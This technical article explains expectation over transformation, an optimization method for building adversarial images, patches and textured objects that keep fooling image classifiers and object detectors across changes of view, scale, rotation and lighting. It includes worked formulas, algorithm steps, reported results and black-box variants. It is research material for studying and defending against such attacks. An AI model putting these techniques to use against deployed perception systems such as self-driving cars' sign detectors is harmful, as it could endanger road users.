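# Expectation over transformation: optimizing adversarial examples that survive changes of view and lighting

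## Why adversarial images fail when the view changes

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is a method for computing adversarial examples that keep working when the viewpoint, scale or lighting changes. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output while a person still sees the original content, such as a photograph of a cat that a program labels as a desktop computer. Athalye and Sutskever (2017) introduced EOT in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, in response to experiments in which ordinary adversarial images stopped working after a slight zoom or a change of camera distance. Those experiments had led some researchers to doubt that adversarial examples posed much danger to a self-driving car, whose camera sees each road sign from many positions.

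### How an attack finds a perturbation

An image classifier takes an array of pixel values and returns a probability for every class on a fixed list. The early experiments on changing views mostly used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and neural networks trained on it, such as Google's Inception v3. A prediction is top-1 correct if the most probable class is the true one, and top-5 correct if the true class is among the five most probable.

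The loss measures how far the network's output is from the right answer. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class, so it is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. To do this, the attacker uses the input gradient, which gives the direction to move each pixel value and how steeply the loss responds.

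The perturbation, δ, is the change made to the image, and the budget, ε, is its maximum allowed size. Most of this work lets each pixel value change by at most ε. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) kept ε at or below 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, because viewers perceive changes of that size as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

The cheapest attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and returns to the budget after each one:

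$$\delta_{k+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x+\delta_k,\,y)\big)$$

Here x is the original image, y its true class, L the loss and α the step size. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1 (or 0 where the entry is 0), and Π clips each entry of δ to the range [−ε, ε]. Kurakin and colleagues used a version of this procedure that changed each pixel value by one unit per step and took 20 steps for ε = 16.

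PGD is good at finding perturbations that cause errors in a single view. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several small test images. The runs ended at perturbations that were far apart but had nearly equal losses, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better perturbations. If they are right, a poor search in the original view does not explain why PGD's perturbations fail when the view changes.

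The formula above describes an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class. A targeted attack instead raises the probability of one chosen wrong class. Both need the gradient, which requires access to the inside of the model. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box if the attacker has little or none and can at most send inputs and read the answers. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) rule out even those queries in their black-box setting, so the attacker has to compute the example on their own model and hope that it also works on the target. The experiments on changing views gave the attacker gradients in nearly every case, which makes the failures more striking.

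### Why a small zoom can undo the attack

Athalye's OpenAI post *Robust adversarial inputs* (17 July 2017) showed a picture of a tabby cat, perturbed so that Inception v3 classified it as a "desktop computer". Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 made "tabby cat" the top label again. In an image 300 pixels wide, that enlargement moves the outermost pixels by about a third of a pixel. In labsix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), a slight rotation had the same effect on a picture of another cat, which Inception v3 had classified as guacamole.

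Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) had already offered an explanation in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*. They argued that, close to a given image, a network behaves roughly like a linear function, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. If w is the list of weights, the perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. The attacker chooses the sign of each entry of δ so that every product moves the score in the same direction. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the sum can be large even though each product is tiny.

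Now apply a transformation t, a crop or a zoom. Since t is itself linear, the score splits into two parts:

$$w\cdot t(x+\delta) = w\cdot t(x) + w\cdot t(\delta)$$

When the view changes, the object's contribution to the network's output changes little, because training has exposed the network to objects at many positions and sizes. The perturbation's contribution shrinks, because its pattern of positive and negative pixel changes now lies over different weights, so many of the products have the wrong sign and cancel the others. Zooming also computes new pixels by averaging neighbouring old ones, which flattens a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel.

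Luo and colleagues tested this on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet with three networks, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG. For each image, they looked for the smallest perturbation that pushed the true class out of the top five. Then they "foveated" the image by cutting out a region and giving the network only that. AlexNet's top-5 accuracy was 78.4% on clean images, fell to 0.5% under attack, and rose to 78.0% when they cropped the perturbed image to the object. GoogLeNet's fell from 87.4% to 1.0%, then rose to 83.1%.

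Cropping also removes distracting background, which might have explained the recovery. To check, Luo and colleagues computed new perturbations for images already cropped to the object, then moved the crop slightly to include about 12% background. AlexNet's accuracy still rose from 1.8% to 76.8%. This result also matters for an attacker who expects a crop, because a perturbation computed for one crop was undone by a different one.

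These figures overstate how well the defence works, however, because a perturbation of minimal size only just pushes the image into the wrong class, and almost any weakening restores the right answer. When Luo and colleagues instead fixed the size of the perturbation, at levels a viewer could hardly see, cropping improved accuracy by 30 to 40%. They also found that a minimal perturbation had to be made about five times larger before the cropped image was misclassified again.

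### Printed images in front of a camera

Kurakin and colleagues put paper and a lens between the attacker and the network. They printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a Nexus 5x phone and fed the photographs to Inception v3, with 102 images for each combination of attack and budget. To measure the damage they defined the destruction rate. Write C for a function that is 1 when the network labels an image correctly and 0 when it does not, and t for the passage through printer and camera. Then

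$$d = \frac{\sum_k C(x_k)\,\big(1-C(x_k+\delta_k)\big)\,C\big(t(x_k+\delta_k)\big)}{\sum_k C(x_k)\,\big(1-C(x_k+\delta_k)\big)}$$

The measure d covers only images that the network classifies correctly when clean and incorrectly when perturbed. It is the share of these that the network classifies correctly again after the transformation. An image that moves from the attacker's chosen class to another wrong class still counts as surviving the transformation, so d understates how much control the attacker loses in a targeted attack.

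The table gives top-1 destruction rates for randomly chosen images and for "prefiltered" ones, whose digital versions the network misclassified with high confidence. The least-likely-class attack targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the clean image.

| Attack | ε = 16, random | ε = 16, prefiltered | ε = 4, random | ε = 4, prefiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (one step) | 12.5% | 5.1% | 46.7% | 32.4% |
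| Basic iterative | 40.4% | 60.0% | 52.4% | 77.5% |
| Least-likely class, iterative | 72.2% | 87.5% | 90.3% | 91.9% |

The attack that fooled Inception most often on digital files fooled it least often on photographs of the printed images. With ε = 16, the iterative least-likely-class method cut top-1 accuracy to 1.0% on the digital files, but accuracy rose to 60.0% on the photographs. With the simpler one-step method, accuracy was about 36% both before and after printing. Kurakin and colleagues attribute the difference to "subtle co-adaptations" among pixels, which repeated steps produce and a camera destroys. This also fits the odd finding that the iterative attacks with ε = 16 did worse on prefiltered images, even though the network had been more confident in its mistakes on them.

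A further test on 1,000 images compared the effects of simulated transformations. Changing brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the adversarial examples from the fast and basic iterative methods, and fewer than 20% of those from the least-likely-class method. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed as many as 80 to 90% of the iterative examples. The linear account predicts roughly this pattern, since uniform brightening preserves the structure of the perturbation and blurring smears it.

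Kurakin and colleagues showed that adversarial examples can survive in the physical world: with the one-step attack, the network misclassified about two thirds of the photographs. But their test hardly varied the view. The researchers held the phone approximately straight above the page in ordinary indoor light. Software then used markers in the corners of each sheet to warp the photograph back into squares of the original size, which removed most of the remaining effect of the camera's angle and distance before the network received the image.

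### Stop signs from a moving car

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) attacked a traffic-sign classifier and, separately, YOLO, an object detector that has to find objects in a scene as well as name them. They perturbed stop signs from their own roadside photographs, using three standard attacks with a very high limit on the perturbation (ε = 51). They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, distances that correspond to a few metres for a full-sized sign.

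At half a metre, YOLO detected 65% of the clean printed signs and 29% of those perturbed with the iterative method. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28% of the clean signs and 27% of the perturbed ones, so the perturbation made almost no difference to detection. Between the two distances, the destruction rate rose from 32% to 86% for the iterative attack and from 51% to 93% for an attack based on a different optimizer, L-BFGS.

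The one-step attack against the classifier was an exception because it survived better from further away, with a destruction rate of 70% at half a metre and only 22% at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues suggested that perturbations computed against the classifier had a coarser pattern, which the camera resolved better from further away. The sample was small, at 30 signs, but the result suggests that each perturbation works best at a particular distance and weakens when the camera is closer or further away.

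Lu and colleagues then fixed larger printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera behind the windscreen, running YOLO on two frames per second. In one run, the detector mistook a perturbed sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognized it in all the others. They attributed these two errors to the low resolution and the detector's natural error rate. In the laboratory, they found one angle, at a distance of about 20 centimetres, from which a perturbed sign was misidentified as a toilet. From these results they argued that a car needs only a running majority vote over its frames, because it will recognize the stop sign in most of them.

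The majority vote can fail even without an attacker. At 1.5 metres the detector missed 72% of the clean printed signs, so a vote over photographs like those would have missed the sign. The attack on YOLO also had a weakness. It pushed every output of the detector towards zero, including the box coordinates, and Lu and colleagues conceded that this wasted effort on irrelevant quantities and may have weakened their examples. They described their test of angles as simple and said it needed proper follow-up.

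### What the failures left open

The title of their paper made a stronger claim than its conclusion, which said that "we might not need to worry" in many real circumstances. Still, the idea was circulating that if a perturbation works from only one spot, physical systems are safe in practice, because cars and robots keep moving. Athalye and Sutskever reproduced the effect behind this idea. A standard PGD perturbation of a cat picture fooled Inception v3 at the original scale but at no other zoom level up to five times.

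These failures leave open whether a different perturbation could do better. PGD optimizes a perturbation for one image in one position, so there was little reason to expect the result to work at a second distance. Luo and colleagues had come closest to testing whether a perturbation could be made to survive such changes, but their attacker prepared for only a single crop. The restarts by Mądry and colleagues also hint at room for improvement, at least for small images. Many very different perturbations fool a network about equally well in the original view, and ordinary PGD settles on one of them without regard to how well it works in any other. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues had already called their success rates a lower bound and expected better ones from attacks that modelled the physical transformation explicitly.

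Later work has not supported this reassurance. By December 2017, three of the stop-sign paper's four authors had built physical objects that did deceive detectors, although the perturbations had to be large (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*). Tracking objects from frame to frame makes an attack on a car's perception harder, but carefully made examples still get through, according to *Weighted Average Precision* (2020). A review by Yan and Yin (2025), *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, still treats the problem as a serious risk.

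In the summer of 2017, a question from Lu and colleagues was still open: "can one construct examples that are adversarial for many or most viewing conditions?" EOT tries to do this by including changes of view in the optimization, so that each step improves the average result over randomly drawn transformations. It had to show whether one small perturbation can work for so many views at once.

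## The objective and how it is optimized

In EOT, the optimizer raises the average result over many random views instead of the result in one view. The gradient steps and the limit on the perturbation can stay the same, so EOT is easy to combine with other attacks, including attacks on object detectors and on models that the attacker can only query.

### From one view to an average over views

Let x be the original image, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, and let x′ = x + δ be the altered image. In a targeted attack on a single view, the attacker solves

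$$\max_{x'}\ \log P(y_{\text{adv}}\mid x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Here y_adv is the wrong class the attacker has chosen, and P(y_adv | x′) is the probability the model gives it. The double bars denote the largest change in any single pixel value, which the condition limits to the usual budget ε. Maximizing this logarithm is the same as minimizing the cross-entropy loss with y_adv in place of the true class.

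EOT puts a transformation between the image and the model, and takes the mean:

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_{\text{adv}}\mid t(x'))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Here t is one transformation, such as a rotation by 12 degrees, and the model receives t(x′). The attacker draws t from the probability distribution T. 𝔼 denotes the expectation, a mean that weights each transformation by its probability. For a printed picture, t turns one image into another. In the 2018 version of the EOT paper, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues also attack solid objects. In that case, x′ is the texture, the colour pattern that covers the shape, and t renders the textured object in a random pose.

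The logarithm makes a given increase in the target's probability count more in views where that probability is low. Raising it from 1% to 2% in one view adds as much to the objective as raising it from 50% to 100% in another, because both changes double it. With only two views, probabilities of 99% and 1% give a mean logarithm of −2.31, while 40% in both gives −0.92, which is the better score.

Researchers usually judge the finished example by its adversariality, the share of sampled transformations under which the model outputs the target class. An image with a target-class probability of 99% in one view and 1% in another has an adversariality of one half. An image with 40% in both views could have an adversariality of zero, one half or one, depending on whether another class gets more than 40% in each view. The objective is therefore only a proxy for the success rate, but it has a usable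 gradient.

### Why the attacker can average gradients

To improve x′, the attacker needs the gradient of a mean over infinitely many transformations, which is rarely possible to compute exactly. An identity gets around this, as explained by Athalye, in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*. With f(z) as shorthand for log P(y_adv | z), it reads

$$\nabla_{x'}\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[f(t(x'))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_{x'}f(t(x'))\big]$$

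The gradient of the mean equals the mean of the gradients, so the attacker can draw a few transformations, compute an ordinary gradient for each and average them. This average is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the true gradient.

For a finite list of transformations, the identity is the rule that the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. For a continuous range, such as all angles between −45 and 45 degrees, the mean is an integral weighted by a density p(t), and the identity requires moving the gradient inside that integral. This is valid if the distribution does not depend on the perturbation and the loss is smooth enough.

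A rotation angle drawn at random meets the condition on the distribution, since the odds of each angle are the same whatever the picture looks like. A defence that cropped images at random, but more often around bright areas, would violate it, because the perturbation could change the odds of each crop. The product rule then produces a second term:

$$\nabla_{x'}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(t(x'))\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{x'}f(t(x'))\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[f(t(x'))\,\nabla_{x'}\log p(t\mid x')\big]$$

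The added term accounts for the change in probabilities, and an attacker who left it out would follow the wrong gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, derived this term for a case in which x′ affects only the distribution. They drew noisy images from a bell curve centred on the current image, so changing the image moved the curve. An attacker can sometimes avoid the term by treating the noise itself as the random draw and adding it to x′, because the distribution then stays fixed and the plain identity holds.

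"Smooth enough" means, roughly, that f(t(x′)) has no jumps as x′ changes and that its slope is bounded on average. Networks such as Inception v3 contain kinks, where the slope changes abruptly, but these are harmless in practice because a random view almost never falls exactly on one. Jumps are a problem, as an example with a one-pixel image shows. The model outputs the target class whenever x′ + t is above zero, with t drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. For any particular t, a tiny change in x′ doesn't affect whether the attack succeeds, so every sampled gradient is zero. Yet the share of successful draws is (1 + x′)/2, which has a slope of one half.

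An attacker who tried to maximize adversariality by averaging its gradients would get no information about how to change the image, which is a good reason to maximize the log probability instead. Transformations that round pixel values to whole numbers, as saving an image file does, cause the same problem.

### One iteration

With the identity in hand, the attack is PGD with a loop over views inside each step:

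1. Draw n transformations t₁, …, tₙ from T.
2. Apply each of them to the current x′ to get n views.
3. Run the model on every view and record the log probability of the target class.
4. Backpropagate, which means using the chain rule to work backwards from each log probability, through the model and then through the transformation, to the pixels of x′.
5. Average the n gradients.
6. Move x′ a small step in the direction of the average.
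7. Clip each pixel value so that it stays within ε of the original and between 0 and 1.

In symbols, with α as the step size,

$$g=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_{x'}\log P(y_{\text{adv}}\mid t_i(x')),\qquad x'\leftarrow \mathrm{clip}(x'+\alpha g)$$

Backpropagating through the transformation aligns the gradients from different views so that the attacker can average them. The model computes each gradient with respect to the pixels of a rotated view, and the same spot on the cat's ear lands on a different pixel in every view. Many transformations of a flat image have the form t(x′) = Ax′ + b, where the matrix A moves and blends pixels and b adds a constant. For these, the chain rule multiplies the view's gradient by the transpose of A. If t is a rotation, this in effect rotates the gradient back by the same angle, so all n gradients refer to the same pixels of x′. Rendering a textured object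 in a given pose has a similar form.

Suppose the gradient of the log probability with respect to one pixel is +0.8, −0.2 and +0.3 in three views. The mean is +0.3, so EOT raises the pixel, while an attack on the second view alone would lower it. With α = 0.01, the pixel rises by 0.003. To a first approximation, this adds 0.0024 to the log probability in the first view, subtracts 0.0006 in the second and adds 0.0009 in the third. Now suppose the pixel started at 0.500, is currently at 0.530, and may change by at most 8/255 (about 0.031) in total. The step would take it to 0.533, and clipping would bring it back to 0.531.

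The mean also depends on the size of each gradient, so its sign can differ from a majority vote. If a pixel's gradients in three views are +0.8, −0.2 and −0.3, two of the three are negative, but the mean is +0.1 and the pixel's value still goes up. An attack that uses the sign of the gradient, as PGD often does, should therefore average the gradients before taking the sign. Taking the signs first would reduce the average to a vote and discard how strongly the pixel affects the objective in each view.

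Changing one pixel may slightly weaken the attack in one view, but changes to other pixels can compensate, and a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values to adjust. Changes to a pixel build up over many steps when the gradients from different views agree, but the pixel hardly changes when they disagree, because the gradients largely cancel. PGD on a single view doesn't average gradients across views, so it also accumulates a fragile pattern of positive and negative changes that a slight zoom disrupts.

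Athalye's published code applies these steps to a photograph of a cat, with Inception v3 as the model and "guacamole" as the target. He first ran a single-view attack with ε = 2/255. The loss fell from 4.19 at step 10 to 0.009 at step 100, so the probability of guacamole rose from about 1.5% to about 99%. When he rotated this image by 22.5 degrees, the attack failed. For the EOT version, he drew ten rotations per step from between −45 and 45 degrees and took 300 steps with ε = 8/255. Inception v3 classified the result as guacamole with high confidence even after the same 22.5-degree rotation.

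The average loss in the EOT run was 0.0035 at step 200, 0.0066 at step 250 and 0.0023 at step 300. Some unevenness is normal, because the attacker estimates the objective from new rotations at every step. The run needed 3,000 gradient evaluations of the network, compared with 100 for the single view. The comparison between the two objectives favors EOT, which had four times the perturbation budget and three times as many steps.

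### Software that does the averaging

Athalye's code defines the mean loss over ten randomly rotated copies of the image. The machine-learning library TensorFlow automatically computes the gradient of that mean, which is the average of the copies' gradients. In effect, he attacked a larger model that rotates its input at random before classifying it.

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes a Python library from IBM that includes the same idea as a reusable component. The component, ExpectationOverTransformations, wraps a classifier. Whenever the attack code requests a prediction or a gradient, the wrapper applies a set number of random transformations and returns the average. The code for PGD needs no changes because the wrapped classifier has the same interface as an ordinary one.

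Averaging predictions does not give quite the same objective as averaging gradients of the loss. Taking the logarithm of an averaged probability penalizes failure in some views less. In the example with two views, probabilities of 99% and 1% average to 50%, whose logarithm is −0.69, while 40% in both views gives −0.92. This reverses the ranking of the two images under the EOT formula. An attacker who wants a perturbation that works in nearly every view therefore needs to know which average the software uses.

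### Keeping the change hard to see

In the first version of EOT, in July 2017, Athalye and Sutskever limited the perturbation with the hard bound ε on each pixel. The 2018 version, on which Athalye's co-authors were Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Kevin Kwok, measures the change in a different place. It compares t(x′) with t(x), the altered and the original object after the same transformation, and takes the mean of the distance d between them:

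$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big]$$

The reason for measuring distance between renderings is clearest for solid objects, where the attacker edits a texture but a viewer sees only renderings of it. One part of the texture may stretch over the top of a turtle's shell while another lies hidden in a fold, and dim light conceals a change that bright light would show. Equal changes to the texture can therefore differ greatly in visibility. The original and perturbed textures are rendered with the same t, so their pose, lighting and background match, and only the perturbation contributes to the distance.

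For d, the researchers used distance in the LAB colour space, which describes a colour by its lightness and its position on a green–red and a blue–yellow axis. LAB is designed so that colours separated by equal distances look about equally different to a person, which is not true of distances between the red, green and blue values in an image file.

A limit on this mean distance would be awkward to enforce. Clipping works for the ε bound because each pixel has its own permitted range, but there is no such simple rule for finding the nearest texture whose renderings differ little enough on average. The 2018 version therefore subtracts a penalty from the objective:

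$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P(y_{\text{adv}}\mid t(x'))-\lambda\,\big\|\mathrm{LAB}(t(x'))-\mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\big\|_2\Big]$$

The double bars with the subscript 2 denote the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the summed squares of all the differences. The same sampled views provide estimates of both terms of the objective, and clipping now only has to keep the values of x′ between 0 and 1. The number λ sets how heavily visibility counts against success. Suppose a change would add 2 to the mean log probability and 10 to the mean LAB distance. At λ = 0.1 the penalty for the added distance is 1, so the change improves the objective, but at λ = 0.3 the penalty is 3 and the change makes the objective worse.

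For flat images, the researchers used one fixed λ. For solid objects, they paired each of ten 3D models with 20 random target classes and tried four preset values of λ for each of the 200 pairs. They report keeping the example with the smallest λ that still maintained 90% adversariality on 100 held-out random transformations. This is puzzling, because a larger λ penalizes distance more heavily, so the least visible of the successful textures should normally come from the largest λ.

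The wording may be left over from Carlini and Wagner's single-view attack, the source of the penalty form. That attack minimizes the squared distance plus c·ℓ(x′), where ℓ is zero once the attack has succeeded by the desired margin. Because c multiplies the adversarial term, the smallest c that works does give the smallest perturbation. Nicolae and colleagues search for it by repeatedly halving its range. A search that fine would have taken a lot of computation for EOT, since each trial value requires a full run over many rendered poses.

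The hard bound guarantees that no pixel of x′ changes by more than ε, which makes attacks with the same ε comparable. The penalty sets no such limit. It depends on the total change in a view, averaged over views, so a conspicuous mark on a small part of the object may add little to it. The researchers acknowledged that some of their examples looked noticeably altered, although a person could still recognize the original class. Success rates from the two versions are not directly comparable because a per-pixel bound and a mean LAB distance measure different things.

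### Other goals, patches and detectors

An untargeted attack changes only the quantity being averaged. The attack in *The Outline of Deception* (2025) places patches along the edges of traffic signs and minimizes the model's mean score for the true class over random rotations, scalings and changes of brightness. The attacker trains a second network to generate the patches, so the averaged gradients pass through the patch to that network's weights.

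This objective uses the true class's probability rather than its logarithm. That makes sense for an untargeted attack, because the logarithm has no lower limit. An optimizer could keep reducing it by pushing the true class from 1% to 0.1% in a view where the model was already wrong. A probability can't fall below 0, so most of the possible reduction lies in the views where the model is still right.

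A patch is a small printed image that the attacker places in a scene. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, extended the mean to cover the scene as well:

$$\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\;t\sim T,\;l\sim L}\big[\log P(y_{\text{adv}}\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

The operator A scales and rotates the patch p according to t, then pastes it into the image x at the location l. X is a set of training images, and L is a distribution over locations. The optimizer changes only the patch, so it does not use the gradients for other pixels. Brown and colleagues also trained a single patch against five ImageNet networks at once, which amounts to averaging over models.

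The patch objective draws a new scene each time, so it averages over images as well as transformations. EOT in its original form perturbs one image so that it stays adversarial under many views. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, call an attack universal if a single perturbation fools the model on all or most inputs. Universality is a separate property from robustness to transformation, and Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues report from preliminary experiments that universal perturbations do not inherently have that robustness.

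Patches can be optimized without a limit on visibility, because the attacker replaces part of the scene and doesn't need to hide the change. For a camouflaged patch, Brown and colleagues proposed an ε bound around a chosen starting image, but in their experiment they instead minimized the distance to a tie-dye pattern.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) again uses an operator that places the patch in the scene under a given scale, rotation, viewpoint and illumination. The object detector then resizes and normalizes the image, and a gradient attack has to backpropagate through those operations too. The detector returns a list of predictions, each with a bounding box, a class label and a confidence score, and the attacker must choose which of these outputs enter the loss. Averaging over views does not correct a poor choice,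 such as choosing box coordinates in Lu and colleagues' attack on stop signs.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) cites ShapeShifter, an attack on the detector Faster R-CNN, as evidence that attacks designed for detectors can remain effective under transformations. EOT is now common in physical attacks, according to *AdvScene* (2026), which also lists terms that attackers add to it. Total variation penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, and a non-printability score penalizes colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Both depend only on the patch, so the attacker can compute them once per step, outside the mean over views.

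### Attacks without access to the gradient

A black-box attacker cannot backpropagate through the model. Ilyas and colleagues estimated the gradient from the model's answers instead. They drew random noise patterns uᵢ as large as the image, added a small multiple σ of each pattern to x′, subtracted the same amount, and compared the results. For m patterns, the estimate is

$$\hat g=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{F(x'+\sigma u_i)-F(x'-\sigma u_i)}{2\sigma}\,u_i$$

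where F is the quantity to be raised. If adding a pattern gives a higher F than subtracting it, the estimate moves towards that pattern, in proportion to the difference. The formula follows from the term for shifting odds, applied to a bell curve around the current image. For EOT, F becomes the mean log probability over random transformations, and the rest of PGD stays the same. The IBM toolbox offers this estimator as another wrapper.

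Ilyas and colleagues tested the combination on Inception v3 with ten ImageNet images, a random target class for each, rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and ε = 0.1. They ran each attack until the model output the target class for more than 90 of 100 sampled rotations. The mean adversariality was 95.7%, but the stopping rule nearly guaranteed a figure above 90%, so the number of queries is more informative. The attacks took an average of 3.78 million queries per image, about 150 times the average of 24,780 for earlier single-view attacks on 1,000 images with ε = 0.05. An attacker with unlimited access to a copy of the model could make that many queries, but rate limits on a commercial service would make the attack very slow.

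## How viewpoint, scale, rotation and lighting are modelled

EOT can optimize a perturbation only for conditions that the attacker can simulate. Each transformation t must therefore be a calculation on pixel values, and a white-box attacker also needs its derivative with respect to those values. Rotation, scaling, translation and perspective move pixels to new positions, while lighting and noise change their values. Once the program has sampled the angle, brightness and other parameters, each of these transformations has the form Ax + b, where x is the vector of pixel values, so its derivative is the matrix A.

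### Rotation, scaling and translation

Measure positions in pixels from the centre of the image. Let (u_s, v_s) be a point in the source image and (u, v) the place where it lands in the transformed view. Turning the picture by an angle θ, enlarging it by a factor s and shifting it by (h_u, h_v) gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\end{pmatrix}=s\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta&-\sin\theta\\\sin\theta&\cos\theta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u_s\\v_s\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}h_u\\h_v\end{pmatrix}$$

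*Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (Sun, Li and Lin, 2021) uses this formula without the scale factor to describe a different attack, which leaves the colours unchanged and searches for the most damaging angle and shift. EOT instead samples the angle and shift at random and optimizes the colours.

Image software usually runs the formula backwards. Mapping source pixels forwards would leave some output pixels without a value, as *Hierarchical Spatial Transformer Network* (2018) points out. Doubling the width and height of an image, for example, spreads its pixels over four times as many positions, so three quarters of them would stay empty. The program instead visits every output pixel and computes where in the source it comes from:

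$$\begin{pmatrix}u_s\\v_s\end{pmatrix}=\frac1s\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta&\sin\theta\\-\sin\theta&\cos\theta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u-h_u\\v-h_v\end{pmatrix}$$

With a rotation of 20 degrees, an enlargement by a factor of 1.25 and no shift, the output pixel at (50, 0) takes its value from the point (37.6, −13.7) in the original image.

Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, use a more general version with six free numbers:

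$$\begin{pmatrix}u_s\\v_s\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}a_{11}&a_{12}&a_{13}\\a_{21}&a_{22}&a_{23}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The third column of the matrix gives the shift because it is multiplied by the added 1. Maps of this form are called affine, and they also include shear, which slants a square into a parallelogram.

### Interpolation and its gradient

The point (37.6, −13.7) lies between four source pixels. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four, in which a pixel's weight falls linearly to zero at a distance of one pixel, horizontally or vertically. If x_mn is the value of the source pixel at column m and row n, the output value is

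$$V=\sum_{m,n}x_{mn}\,\max(0,\,1-|u_s-m|)\,\max(0,\,1-|v_s-n|)$$

The table shows this calculation for some example pixel values. In the last column, the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to the output pixel is taken to be 2.

| Source pixel | Value | Weight | Contribution to V | Gradient received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (37, −14) | 0.50 | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 0.140 | 0.56 |
| (38, −14) | 0.60 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.252 | 0.84 |
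| (37, −13) | 0.40 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.048 | 0.24 |
| (38, −13) | 0.80 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.144 | 0.36 |

The weights add up to 1, and the output value is 0.584. The derivative of V with respect to a source pixel is that pixel's weight, so the gradient at each source pixel is its weight times the gradient at the output.

Several output pixels can use the same source pixel, so the gradient for that source pixel is the sum of their contributions. The next output pixel to the right gives (38, −14) a weight of about 0.63. If the gradient at that output pixel is −1, the total for (38, −14) drops from 0.84 to 0.21. In matrix form, each row of A holds the weights for one output pixel, and each column holds the weights of one source pixel across all output pixels. Multiplying the output gradients by the transpose of A sums the contributions in each column.

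Interpolation also helps explain which patterns survive a change of view. Suppose a checkerboard perturbation adds ε to two diagonally opposite pixels in the table and subtracts ε from the other two. The output then changes by (0.28 − 0.42 − 0.12 + 0.18)ε, or −0.08ε, so the pattern keeps 8% of its strength and its sign flips. Because the gradient passes back through the same weights, EOT gains almost nothing from building such a pattern.

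Jaderberg and colleagues warn that shrinking an image by reading only the nearest few pixels can cause aliasing, in which fine detail turns into false patterns. The adversarial patch attack in *Vision Transformers* (2025) shrinks patches to as little as 25% of their original size. At that scale, plain bilinear sampling would read about a quarter of the source pixels and give the rest no gradient in that view. A real camera averages the light from the whole surface, so the simulation needs to blur the image before shrinking it.

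At the border, some output pixels come from points outside the source image. For these pixels, the sum above returns zero, which is black, and no gradient flows back. A square picture turned by 22.5 degrees at its original size leaves about 13% of the frame uncovered. If the program always fills these corners with black, the perturbation may come to depend on them. The program can instead fill them with a random background colour, which enters through b, or repeat the edge pixels, which then collect the gradients of all their copies.

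### Perspective

An affine map keeps parallel lines parallel, but in a photograph of a sign taken from the side, the far edge looks shorter than the near one. For a flat surface, a three-by-three matrix called a homography describes this effect:

$$k\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}q_{11}&q_{12}&q_{13}\\q_{21}&q_{22}&q_{23}\\q_{31}&q_{32}&q_{33}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u_s\\v_s\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

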